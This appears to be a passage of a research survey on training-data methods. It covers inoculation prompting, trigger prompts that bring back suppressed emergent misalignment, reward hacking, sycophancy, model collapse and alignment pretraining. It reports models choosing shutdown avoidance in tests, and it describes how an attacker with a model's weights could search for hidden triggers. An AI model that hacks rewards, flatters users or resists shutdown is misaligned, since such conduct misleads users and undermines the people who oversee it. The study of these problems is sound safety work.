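Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try a variant in which the prompt describes the judge instead of the behaviour. Each training prompt carries a label for how reliable or biased the feedback on that row is. In use, the developer changes the label to describe a better judge than any in the training data, rather than removing it. The method relies on the model knowing roughly how responses vary with the judge and being able to extend the pattern.

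In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political writing from four points of view, two progressive and two conservative, with a label for each. They then asked for unbiased writing, which the training data didn't contain. A judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with the labels shuffled. The shuffled version shows that extra text in the prompt wasn't enough. But the original model, given the same request for unbiased writing, scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little under half of what the biased data had destroyed. (It also refused more often.)

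The other experiment used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and each prompt stated how suggestible the judge was, as a number $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned $s$, so agreeing earned more whenever $s$ was above 1. After training, the researchers set $s$ to 0 in the prompt, describing a stricter judge than any the model had seen.

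On average, the model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. Six of the nine runs learned to use the label, but the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. Harris and colleagues present both experiments as a proof of concept and didn't compare the method with inoculation.

Their method has a disadvantage compared with inoculation because it still needs a special prompt after training. The better behaviour appears only when the prompt describes a strict judge, and sycophancy rose again as the prompt described a more suggestible one. Anyone who can edit that description can therefore bring the sycophancy back.

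## Suppressed behaviour that returns under certain prompts

Inoculation needs no special prompt after training, but whatever the model learned under the training prompt stays in its weights. Suppose a model trained on rows like `Extract` writes honest code throughout a test. It may never have learned to hack, in which case it hacks no more than the original model under any prompt. It may have learned to hack only in certain contexts, such as prompts that resemble its training data. Or it may hack in ordinary use but not in the test, for example because the testers started every question with an instruction to be helpful and users don't.

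A low score under one kind of prompt is consistent with all three cases, so we need tests under other prompts to tell them apart. Dubiński and colleagues ran such tests on several remedies for EM and found that misbehaviour often came back. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for misbehaviour that appears only when cues from the model's training are present.

### An innocent reason in the prompt

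The original research on emergent misalignment included a dataset that seemed harmless. It paired the same insecure code that made other models broadly misaligned with requests in which users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models fine-tuned on this dataset answered the standard test questions well, apparently because the reason explained the code without any bad intent.

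Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data and asked it the eight standard questions, both plainly and with extra text that presented each question as preparation for a class. Almost none of the answers to the plain questions were misaligned, compared with 7.1% of the answers to the classroom versions. Asked about gender roles, for example, the model gave a thoughtful answer to the plain question and a crudely sexist one to the classroom version. The researchers excluded answers containing code, so the model wasn't just repeating what it had practised. A control model trained on secure code stayed near zero on both versions, which shows that the classroom text doesn't cause misalignment by itself.

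GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned under the classroom text. Giving an innocent reason for bad examples therefore only sometimes creates a trigger.

### Dilution and later training

Real training sets usually mix a few bad examples with many good ones, but this also hides the problem more than it solves it. GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. A prompt that asked for answers in a code-like format raised the rate to 25.0%, and cutting the share of insecure code to 20% only lowered it to 22.3%. The same cut lowered GPT-4.1's rate somewhat more, from 43.3% to 31.2%.

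Code and chat look so different that a model can easily learn separate behaviours for them. To make this harder, the researchers wrote a training set entirely of recipes, in which only the fish dishes contained something poisonous. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but on versions of three questions that mentioned the sea or fishing, the rates were 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%. The misbehaviour was tied to a subject, but it took forms unrelated to recipes.

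Training on harmless data *after* the insecure code worked much better than dilution. After 10,000 harmless chat examples, GPT-4o's rate under the code-like format was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate for plain questions.

### The inoculation prompt as a trigger

To inoculate GPT-4.1, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on insecure code with an instruction that called the assistant malicious. The model then gave misaligned answers under prompts that only asked it to be honest or truthful. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this. The highest rate of misaligned answers under any prompt they tried, including the original instruction, was 31%.

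Another experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary rows with 90 in which the assistant answers personal questions as Hitler would have. The 90 questions shared an unusual format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated ten models with an instruction about role-play, and seven of them then said it at most 1% of the time. When the instruction was put back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100%, much higher than without inoculation. Some prompts that told the model to do the opposite also brought the persona back. The results varied widely between training runs. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only near-copies of that prompt brought the persona back.

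These models learned from responses they would not have written themselves, which may make the suppressed behaviour more likely to return. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set. They removed every answer containing a word that starts with "a", since a model trained on its own unfiltered output would barely change. When they tested GPT-4.1 with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Prompts with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered misaligned answers. Training on its own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

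Written reasoning seems to help too. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after training on Qwen's answers, and 3.1% when Qwen had reasoned first and the training data included its reasoning. When the researchers removed that reasoning and kept only the answers, the rate was still only 6.3%, so the reasoning text can't explain the whole drop. Either the answers themselves were different or the empty reasoning markers had some effect.

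Inoculation may have looked better in Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, where it reduced broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, because the models learned from their own responses and reasoned throughout. But the tests left out the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't show how the models would behave with it.

### Any fixed prompt can do this

A prompt can trigger bad behaviour without asking for it. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model can learn to show the trained behaviour only after that sentence. The behaviour then looks weaker in tests that omit the sentence, whether or not the sentence explained it. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from this mismatch between training and testing, as Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters*.

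Two members of that team had already looked for this effect by repeating seven published inoculation experiments with extra controls. One control used an irrelevant fixed prompt, such as a fact about Venus or a description of the assistant as a perfume designer. At least one irrelevant prompt reduced EM in the experiments with bad medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking, though less reliably than real inoculation. Even training with a model's default system prompt and testing with a different, equally bland one lowered EM. Here the test hides the behaviour, which can happen in any fine-tuning study that changes the system prompt between training and testing.

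The other control replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with up to several thousand rewordings of it. The protection should survive this if it depends on the instruction's meaning, and fade if it depends on the exact wording. The results were mixed. For a model learning both French and a habit of writing in capitals, a single fixed prompt suppressed the capitals and nearly all the French, and rewording brought back the French but not the capitals. But rewording removed all of the protection against EM with insecure code, and most of it with reward hacking.

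These experiments used one training run per condition, mostly on small models. Rewording may also weaken real inoculation, because some versions ask for the behaviour less clearly or the model takes longer to connect the different versions. So the control can show that the exact wording matters, but not how much of the benefit was spurious. The two researchers still think that when inoculation works well, most of its benefit comes from real inoculation. This fits the finding by Wichers and colleagues that unrelated instructions protected much less than relevant ones.

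They also point out that the instruction used for `Extract` describes exactly the behaviour in the training rows, so a model that obeys it has almost nothing to learn from them, good or bad. A low hacking rate may then only mean that training had little effect. Testing whether the model has learned the useful skill would show whether this happened.

### What makes a prompt a trigger

A rough way to picture all this is to treat the model's behaviour under a prompt $C$ as a blend:

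$$T(C)\approx\bigl(1-w(C)\bigr)\,T_0+w(C)\,T_s$$

Here $T_s$ is the rate of misbehaviour under the training prompt, $T_0$ is the rate under unrelated prompts, and $w(C)$, between 0 and 1, is how much the model treats prompt $C$ like the training prompt. If $T_0$ is 1% and $T_s$ is 48%, a prompt with $w=0.2$ produces misbehaviour about 10% of the time. Tests on prompts with $w$ close to zero only measure $T_0$. Nobody can tell $w$ from a prompt's wording, since even a prompt that forbids the behaviour can bring it back.

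Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a better guide inside the model. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice and tested them under many system prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activations $h(q,C)$ at the last token before the response to a question $q$, and compared them with the average $\mu$ over the inoculated training rows:

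$$a(C)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\bigl(h(q,C),\,\mu\bigr)$$

$Q$ is a set of questions that were not used to measure misbehaviour. A high $a(C)$ means the prompt puts the model in a state like the one it was in during training. The table gives the rank correlation with how strongly each prompt brought the behaviour back. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agree exactly.

| Behaviour and model size | Hidden-state similarity | Similarity of meaning between the prompts |
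|---|---|---|
| EM, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| EM, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Some of the prompts openly asked for bad advice or capitals, which probably makes the behaviour easier to predict, and the result is only a correlation from one model family. Still, a developer can compute $a(C)$ for thousands of candidate prompts without generating any responses, then test the ones with the highest scores. This requires the model's activations and the training prompt, which an outside tester may not have.

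### Adding clean examples

If every row is inoculated, the model never sees how to behave when nobody asks for the unwanted behaviour. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with stratified inoculation. They pair a small set of clean rows, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one, with varied ordinary prompts, including some that forbid the unwanted behaviour. All other rows get the inoculation prompt. In a set of 10,000 rows with 500 clean ones, each clean row appears five times, so that clean rows make up a quarter of the training run.

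Across six combinations of traits and models, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under prompts that didn't request it, and on average it preserved more of the wanted behaviour than plain inoculation. It still preserved more when plain inoculation repeated the same clean rows equally often, so the varied prompts account for part of the gain. It also worked on kinds of prompt missing from the clean rows, though it left more unwanted behaviour than training on clean data alone.

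A bad row among the clean ones teaches the model to misbehave under ordinary prompts, and such errors made the results much worse. Inoculating a good row by mistake did little harm. A developer should pick only rows that are almost certainly good, since as little as 1% of the data can be enough. Every row in the coding set by Wichers and colleagues is a hack, so someone would have to write the clean rows first.

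Models trained with an inoculation prompt still misbehave when a prompt asks them to. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this misbehaviour by also pairing the inoculation prompt with clean responses during training, but replacing half the bad responses with clean ones cut it by only about half.

### A marker that users can't type

Anyone can type an English inoculation prompt. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) use a made-up token instead. They add it to the model and train only the list of numbers that represents it, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait, until the token stands for that trait. They then use the token as the whole inoculation prompt and include clean rows, as in stratified inoculation. They delete it after training, before the model is released, and no typed text can produce it.

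With dangerous sports advice, typing the English instruction or something close to it made Qwen3.6-27B misaligned in 32% of answers after stratified inoculation, but in only 0.1% after inoculation with the new token. The results on Python exercises with hard-coded answers, the task that `Extract` comes from, were less complete:

| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Hacks when asked to | Hacks otherwise | Correct code |
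|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 96.1% | 96.3% | – |
| Stratified inoculation, English prompt | 75.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% |
| Inoculation with the new token | 29.7% | 4.4% | 65.1% |

The original Qwen model hacked 31.5% of the time when asked to, so the new token left that rate about the same. The method made little difference to Gemma, which already hacked almost every time it was asked to. The method also failed to contain sycophancy and harassment, and OLMo lost some of the wanted behaviour.

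The model first has to learn a meaning for the token. When Africa and Holmes skipped that step, short typed strings could bring the bad behaviour back. Even with a trained token, the behaviour is only hidden, and it returns when someone puts the token back. An attacker with the model's weights could also search for a text string that brings it back. Such a search largely succeeded on Gemma, partly succeeded on OLMo and failed on Qwen. The method therefore suits a model on a company's servers better than one with public weights.

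### Teaching the marker during midtraining

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, give a new token its meaning much earlier, during midtraining. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special quarantine mode and behave well outside it. These documents explain what the marker means, whereas the harmfulness tags used in pretraining mark bad text. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using system prompts that put it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

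The rate of risky advice fell from 49% to 21%, and the average on six broader tests of misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. Ordinary inoculation reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests, without midtraining. The inoculation training used 64 wordings of the instruction, so its benefit can't come from one fixed sentence. The midtraining method was also hard to tune. It didn't work consistently with a 30-billion-parameter model, and six times as much midtraining text made the results worse.

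Even without the special token, ordinary words that suggested a test environment also raised the rate of risky advice, from 21% to between 38% and 51%. The same words had no effect before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice. One likely reason is that the training prompts put the token inside English sentences, and the model associated the behaviour partly with those sentences. Africa and Holmes avoided this by using the token alone.

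Part of the training task can also become a trigger. In a reinforcement learning experiment, each prompt combined a request for advice with detailed formatting rules, and the reward favoured both giving dangerous advice and following the rules. The midtrained models misbehaved more when a question came with formatting rules. This hardly happened with inoculation prompting.

### What a test has to include

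A test of any reframing method needs several models for comparison, because a low rate of misbehaviour has several possible explanations:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The original model, under every test prompt | Does the prompt cause the behaviour without any training? |
| A model trained on good responses to the same requests | Would any training on this subject have the same effect? |
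| A model trained on the bad rows with no reframing | How much was there to suppress? |
| A model trained with a fixed but irrelevant prompt | How much comes from the mismatch between training and testing? |
| A model trained with many rewordings of the instruction | How much depends on the exact words? |

Riché and colleagues provide a good starting set of test prompts. They use no system prompt, an unrelated one, and others that negate the inoculation prompt, copy its sentence structure, use its keywords in a harmless sense, or mention the subject of the training data. A tester should add the inoculation prompt and prompts in the format of the training rows. Chat questions aren't enough to test a model that writes code or uses tools. In Anthropic's study, safety training removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

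The result to report is the worst prompt, not the average. If $\mathcal C$ is the set of test prompts, that is

$$G=\max_{C\in\mathcal C}\bigl[T_{\text{trained}}(C)-T_{\text{original}}(C)\bigr]$$

If one prompt in ten raises misbehaviour by 30 points and the rest have no effect, the average rise is 3 points. The tester should also measure the wanted skill under the same prompts, since a method that stops the model from learning anything would get a perfect $G$. The tester also needs several training runs, because one run may produce no trigger and another a strong one.

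Small samples can miss rare behaviour. If none of $n$ independent answers is misaligned, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. The usual 800 answers (eight questions, 100 times each) therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.37%. Repeated answers to the same question aren't fully independent, so the real limit is higher.

All of this assumes that the tester knows what the bad training rows looked like. A tester who doesn't know has to search for triggers. Riché and colleagues had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each of their models, collected the prompts that drew out the most harm from any model, and tried all of them on every model. Their own method, which replaces the inoculation prompt with a removable set of weights, showed no more misalignment than the original model. They call this weak evidence that no triggers remain, and a search of that size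 can't provide much more.

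## Selected text compared with generated text

Prompt reframing leaves the responses unchanged, while the other operations change the text a model learns from, either by selecting existing texts or by writing new ones.

Under the reweighting formula, selection can make a text more or less common but can't add one, so it can narrow the range of the data but not widen it. Because every remaining text comes from the original source, the judge can't introduce new factual errors, but it can introduce a preference. If a quality classifier gives dialect low scores, the selected data will contain less dialect, whether or not anyone intended that.

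Generation can supply text that the collected data lacks, such as a correct `Extract` when every row is a hack. But the new text comes with the generator's mistakes and turns of phrase. It also tends to vary less than human writing, because models favour likely continuations and developers often choose sampling settings that make those continuations even more likely.

Many datasets combine selection and generation. Best-of-n sampling generates several model outputs and then selects one, so the result has both the generator's habits and the judge's preferences. A light edit of a human text can be closer to pure selection. In web pages cleaned by RefineX, people wrote every remaining word and a model chose which ones to keep. In Safety Pretraining's rewrites, a person supplied the facts and a model wrote the sentences. Labelling a dataset "human" or "synthetic" therefore isn't much help in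 predicting its likely faults, and it is more useful to ask what wrote the words and what chose them.

### The model-collapse argument

The best-known worry about generated text is that models trained on it get worse with each generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Their argument has four premises:

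1. Models write a growing share of the text on the web, so later models train on the output of earlier ones.
2. Each model learns from a finite sample, and rare things are sometimes missing from it.
3. A model can't write about something it never learned, so the next sample won't contain it either.
4. Each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, so nothing brings the lost material back.

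When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first ("early" collapse), and then variety shrinks until the output barely resembles the original data ("late" collapse). This happens even if every model perfectly reproduces the proportions in its training data.

Suppose three of a dataset's 1,000 rows concern a rare disease. A perfect model learns that 0.3% of rows concern the disease and writes 1,000 new rows. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. If two rows mention it, the next model learns a share of 0.2%, and so on.

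| Generations | Chance that the disease has vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 76% |

Across many repetitions, the data still contains an average of three rows about the disease, because these rows become more common in some of the runs where they survive. A check of average frequencies would not reveal the problem. The risk of losing the rows depends more on their number than on their share of the data. With 300 such rows in a set of 100,000, the chance of losing them all would take more than 800 generations to reach one half.

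Real models add their own errors, because they may be too small to represent the data or training may fit them badly. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue every passage, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

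Some of that decline probably came from generating the text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation and so discards unusual ones. Ordinary sampling may lose variety more slowly.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that models would get worse first for low-resource languages and marginalised communities, because these are often in the rare parts of the data.

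### Keeping the original data

The fourth premise is the easiest to reject, because developers don't have to throw away their old data. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, performance fell only slightly. In the disease example, adding 100 randomly chosen original rows to each round gives a 27% chance that at least one is about the disease, so the subject can come back after it has vanished.

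In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation write a new set of the same size. The loss on test stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the earlier stories as well.

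GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the original data doesn't have to be human-written to have this stabilising effect, as long as it stays in the training set.

The researchers also worked out the result for linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly or bound it. If $c$ is the error of the first model, the error after $n$ generations follows these patterns:

| Training data for each generation | Error grows like | At $n=10$ |
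|---|---|---|
| Only the newest set | $c\,n$ | $10c$ |
| Only generated data, but more each time | $c\,(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n)$ | $2.9c$ |
| Everything so far, including the original | at most $c\,(1+\tfrac14+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2})$ | $1.55c$ |

The last sum never exceeds 1.65, no matter how many generations follow. In the middle row, the original data is missing and the error still grows without limit, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more data.

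Keeping the data doesn't always work this well. In an experiment with image models trained on faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also cites Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that collapse persists when real and generated data are mixed.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has avoided it if its error stays below some limit, but such a model can still be worse than one trained on real data alone. A developer who cares about a particular rare subject needs a narrower test. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes estimating the chance that coverage of a rare category drops below a chosen fraction of its original level within a fixed number of rounds.

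### Checking generated text

Developers rarely train on raw model output. They test, rank or correct it first, which adds information the generator didn't have. According to *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, a person who picks one sample out of 1,024 adds just under 10 bits of information, and a comment pointing out a mistake can be especially valuable.

A model can learn something new from its own output. The standard objection is that processing data can't create information that wasn't already there, which is true, but models extract only part of the information in their data, and more computation can extract more of it. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet a language model can learn a lot from games played by a strong chess program, because those games contain the results of searches that the model has no time to run. Training on the best of $n$ answers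 works similarly, since it teaches the model to do in one attempt what used to take $n$.

Checking makes generated text more accurate, but it doesn't restore variety. A test that rejects bad rows about the rare disease doesn't supply good ones. Checking may even speed up the loss of variety if rows about rare subjects are harder to verify and the pipeline drops whatever it can't confirm. Developers therefore have reason to keep the original data for its range and check the generated data for errors.

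### Repeated curation

A checked dataset also reflects the preferences of whoever checks it, and these build up over generations of models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues studied this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), with image generators in mind. These tools often offer the user four pictures to choose from, and the chosen pictures end up in the next model's training data.

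In their model, a curator sees $K$ samples and picks sample $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward $r(x)$ measures how much the curator likes it. The next model learns the distribution of the picks. If $K$ is large and each model learns that distribution exactly, then

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

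This has the same form as the solution to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where training maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. After $t$ rounds of curation, the equivalent penalty strength is $1/t$. The model therefore optimises the reward more strongly with each round, although nobody trains on the reward directly or has to write it down.

Even a curator's mild preference can come to dominate a model's answers over repeated rounds of selection. Suppose 1% of the answers flatter the user, and the curator prefers a flattering answer to an honest one 60% of the time. Each round then multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5, so the share of flattering answers rises to 37% after 10 rounds and 97% after 20. If the curator only compares two answers at a time, the share grows more slowly, by about 20% per round at first.

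Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward keeps rising as long as some samples get a higher reward than others. In the end, only samples with the highest available reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. So the final model's outputs can still vary, but only in ways the curator doesn't care about.

If the curator is wrong, the process converges just as reliably on what the curator wrongly prefers. Repeated weak selection adds up to strong selection, like best-of-n over many draws, so a judge that looks safe in the first round may not be safe in the twentieth.

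The preference doesn't have to be deliberate either. In one experiment, the researchers generated 50,000 small images per round and kept 2,500, favouring those a classifier could identify with confidence. The reward didn't specify any kind of object, but the mix of objects became more and more uneven over ten rounds, presumably because some kinds were easier for the classifier to recognise.

Real data limits the drift. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of curated generated data to real data in each round. If $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds

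$$-\log\bigl(1-\lambda(K-1)\bigr)$$

With four pictures to choose from, this guarantee applies only if less than a quarter of the training data is generated. In the image experiment, the mix of objects stayed roughly balanced when a third of the data was generated, so real data can help where the proof doesn't apply.

Adding real data may not be enough against a hostile curator. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an experiment on the same kind of images, in which attackers made some of the selections to mislead the model. Real data moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount failed to protect the model.

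### When filtering stops paying

Training on selected human text avoids these loops, but discarding text has its own cost. Mohri and colleagues, whose larger models did best on unfiltered text, compared each dataset $D$ at its best, whatever the computing cost:

$$\mathcal{L}^\star(D)=\min_{M,N}\;\ell\bigl(\mathcal{A}(D,M,N)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the training procedure, $M$ the number of parameters, $N$ the number of training steps and $\ell$ the resulting loss. This favours the larger dataset, because a developer with unlimited computing power can always get more out of it.

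The computing power needed grows quickly with dataset size. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, a filtered version that keeps 13% of it, after about one pass over 670 million tokens. With 2 billion tokens it took about three passes, and with 10 billion about ten. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that for 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, the crossover would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as the largest training run they cite. This figure is very rough because the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in data.

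They suggest that a large model can keep junk apart from useful text, while a small one has to share its limited capacity between them. Random strings of letters, for instance, did less harm as models grew. False text that looks just like good text would be an exception, such as many pages stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen. In a small check of four subjects, web pages that supported the right answers to test questions outnumbered pages that contradicted them by more than ten to one.

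That exception matters for generated data because a language model's mistakes are usually fluent and look like good text. The web text in this study dates from before 2023, so it contains little model output. The researchers don't know whether more model output would change the result.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-baseline, which keeps roughly the best tenth of RefinedWeb. With the same total amount of training, ten passes over the smaller set gave better results on 22 tasks than one pass over the larger set.

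This result required increasing weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small and discourages memorisation. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.550 when all its filtered text was new. When it trained ten times on a tenth as much text, it scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. Repetition still lowered the score, but by less than using worse text did.

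Fang and colleagues expect heavy repetition to lose to looser filtering when data is much scarcer than computing power, which is the case Mohri and colleagues studied, so their results are compatible. The largest Apple runs used about $2\times10^{22}$ operations, a tiny fraction of the projected crossover. *TBDFiltering* (2026) also found a clear benefit from filtering with models trained on 172 billion tokens. For now, a quality filter mainly saves computing power, which most developers still have reason to do.

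Documents can also be repeated, not just kept or deleted. Fang and colleagues got better results by choosing how many copies of each document to include based on its quality. When good text was plentiful, one copy of each of the best documents worked best. When it was scarcer, they did better with extra copies of the best documents and fewer of the rest.

### Removing stories about bad AI, or adding good ones

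The trade-off is different for text about AI. Web text contains a lot of science fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model learning to play an AI assistant may draw on it. A developer could remove this material or add examples of AI systems behaving well.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared selected text with generated text by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, they removed documents that discussed AI or described other intelligent non-humans in a negative way, about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept everything and added generated documents, which made up about 1% of the data. These included news stories, research papers and film plots in which an AI faces a difficult choice, and the AI always chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

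Each test question gave a scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers had written documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back another 1,503.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
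| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. A likely reason is that the filtered model was trained on almost no examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, so it had little to base its choice on. The generated documents often described the AI considering the harmful option and explained why it refused.

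The two sets of generated documents also serve as controls for each other. The same kinds of models wrote both, so the improvement can't come just from training on more text in the style of a careful assistant. Maini and colleagues' rewrites had no such control.

The 9% figure still overstates the effect, because each matched question had an average of about 2,800 documents describing the right choice in similar situations. The held-back questions are a fairer test, though one model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote all the questions in the same two-option format. Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. Each dataset had only one training run.

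The advantage lasted through further training. After the same SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on stories of misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered model at this point, so adding bad examples in pretraining doesn't reliably produce a worse finished model.

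Developers wouldn't have to restart pretraining from scratch to use the method, because adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding ten times as many throughout. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven ability tests, which might partly be chance. The method also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, so it doesn't protect a model from bad fine-tuning data.

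### Would a model see through the stories?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a self-described speculative online post, argues that this approach could fail with more capable models. Language models are good at guessing who wrote a text, and no other document in the corpus refers to the events in the generated stories. A capable model might therefore recognise the stories as fabrications. It might then conclude that its developers had tried to deceive it about the world, and take on the character of a child who rebels after discovering that its parents lied.

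The first step is plausible. The post cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues showing that models can learn how reliable a kind of document is and weight it accordingly. But a commenter pointed to a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, in which the stated reliability of a source made little difference to whether models absorbed generated documents. The post's author replied that the study used about 20 million tokens, against about 11 billion in alignment pretraining, and that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge remained fragile.

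No direct evidence supports the second step, from recognising the stories to resenting them. Another reader noted that models train on generated text for many purposes, so there is no obvious reason to single out these documents. A model is also unlikely to reflect on its makers during pretraining, before it has a settled character. It would have to recall the documents in detail later and then draw the hostile conclusion.

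Developers can avoid most of the problem by labelling the documents as stories written to show how an AI should behave. The method doesn't obviously depend on the model believing that the events happened, although nobody has yet tested this at scale. Developers could also select and repeat real documents that describe cooperative AI instead of generating new ones. This would remove the fabrication, but there may not be enough such documents.

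### Letting each model curate the next corpus

A model trained on cleaner text might also be a better judge of what to remove. Young, in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes using each model to filter the data for its successor. Let $C_n$ be the corpus in round $n$, $M_n$ the model trained on it, and $\phi$ a written description of acceptable content. The model gives each document $d$ a harm score, and the next corpus keeps those that score below a threshold $\tau$:

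$$C_{n+1}=\{\,d\in C_n:\ \mathrm{score}(M_n,d,\phi)<\tau\,\}$$

The process must eventually stop because documents can only leave the corpus. When it stops, the model classifies every document it trained on as acceptable. If every round removes a fraction $p$ of the remaining harmful documents, a fraction $(1-p)^n$ of the original harmful documents remains after $n$ rounds.

A model's approval of its training data doesn't show that the data is good, since a model trained on propaganda may also approve of its data. The assumption of a constant $p$ is doubtful too, because similar filters tend to miss the same documents. Young accepts that the returns may diminish but points out that if the first round catches 80% and the second catches half the rest, the two rounds still remove 90%.

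Mistakes in the other direction also add up. If each round wrongly removes 5% of the remaining good documents, ten rounds remove 40% of the good documents in the starting corpus. Young's formula, which is meant to limit the loss of useful text, doesn't allow for such mistakes. For example, deleting the whole corpus would break the limit whenever some useful documents are harmless.

It is also unclear whether training a model on cleaner data makes it better at judging text. Young suggests that harmful text will stand out as unfamiliar to a model that has seen little of it. But Rathi and Radford's filtered models struggled to tell branches of medicine apart. Similarly, a model trained on cleaner data might recognise harmful text in general but fail to distinguish a threat from a news report about one. Nobody has yet run the full procedure, so this remains a guess.

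The proposal's best feature is that people can inspect the result by reading a random sample of the final corpus, which is much easier than interpreting a model's weights. But a clean sample only puts a statistical limit on how much harmful text remains. If 3,000 sampled documents contain nothing harmful, up to about 0.1% of the corpus could still be harmful, or a million documents in a billion. Readers may also miss harm that comes from combining several harmless documents, or signals in model-written text that have no visible connection to the trait they pass on.

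## Traits that pass through filtered model outputs

A developer who generates responses with a model and trains on only the good ones assumes that good-looking examples produce a good model. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail in at least two ways. An example can have a good answer but contain reasoning the developer doesn't want the model to copy. An example can also pass on a trait even when a careful reader would find no sign of it.

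### Honest answers with hacks in the reasoning

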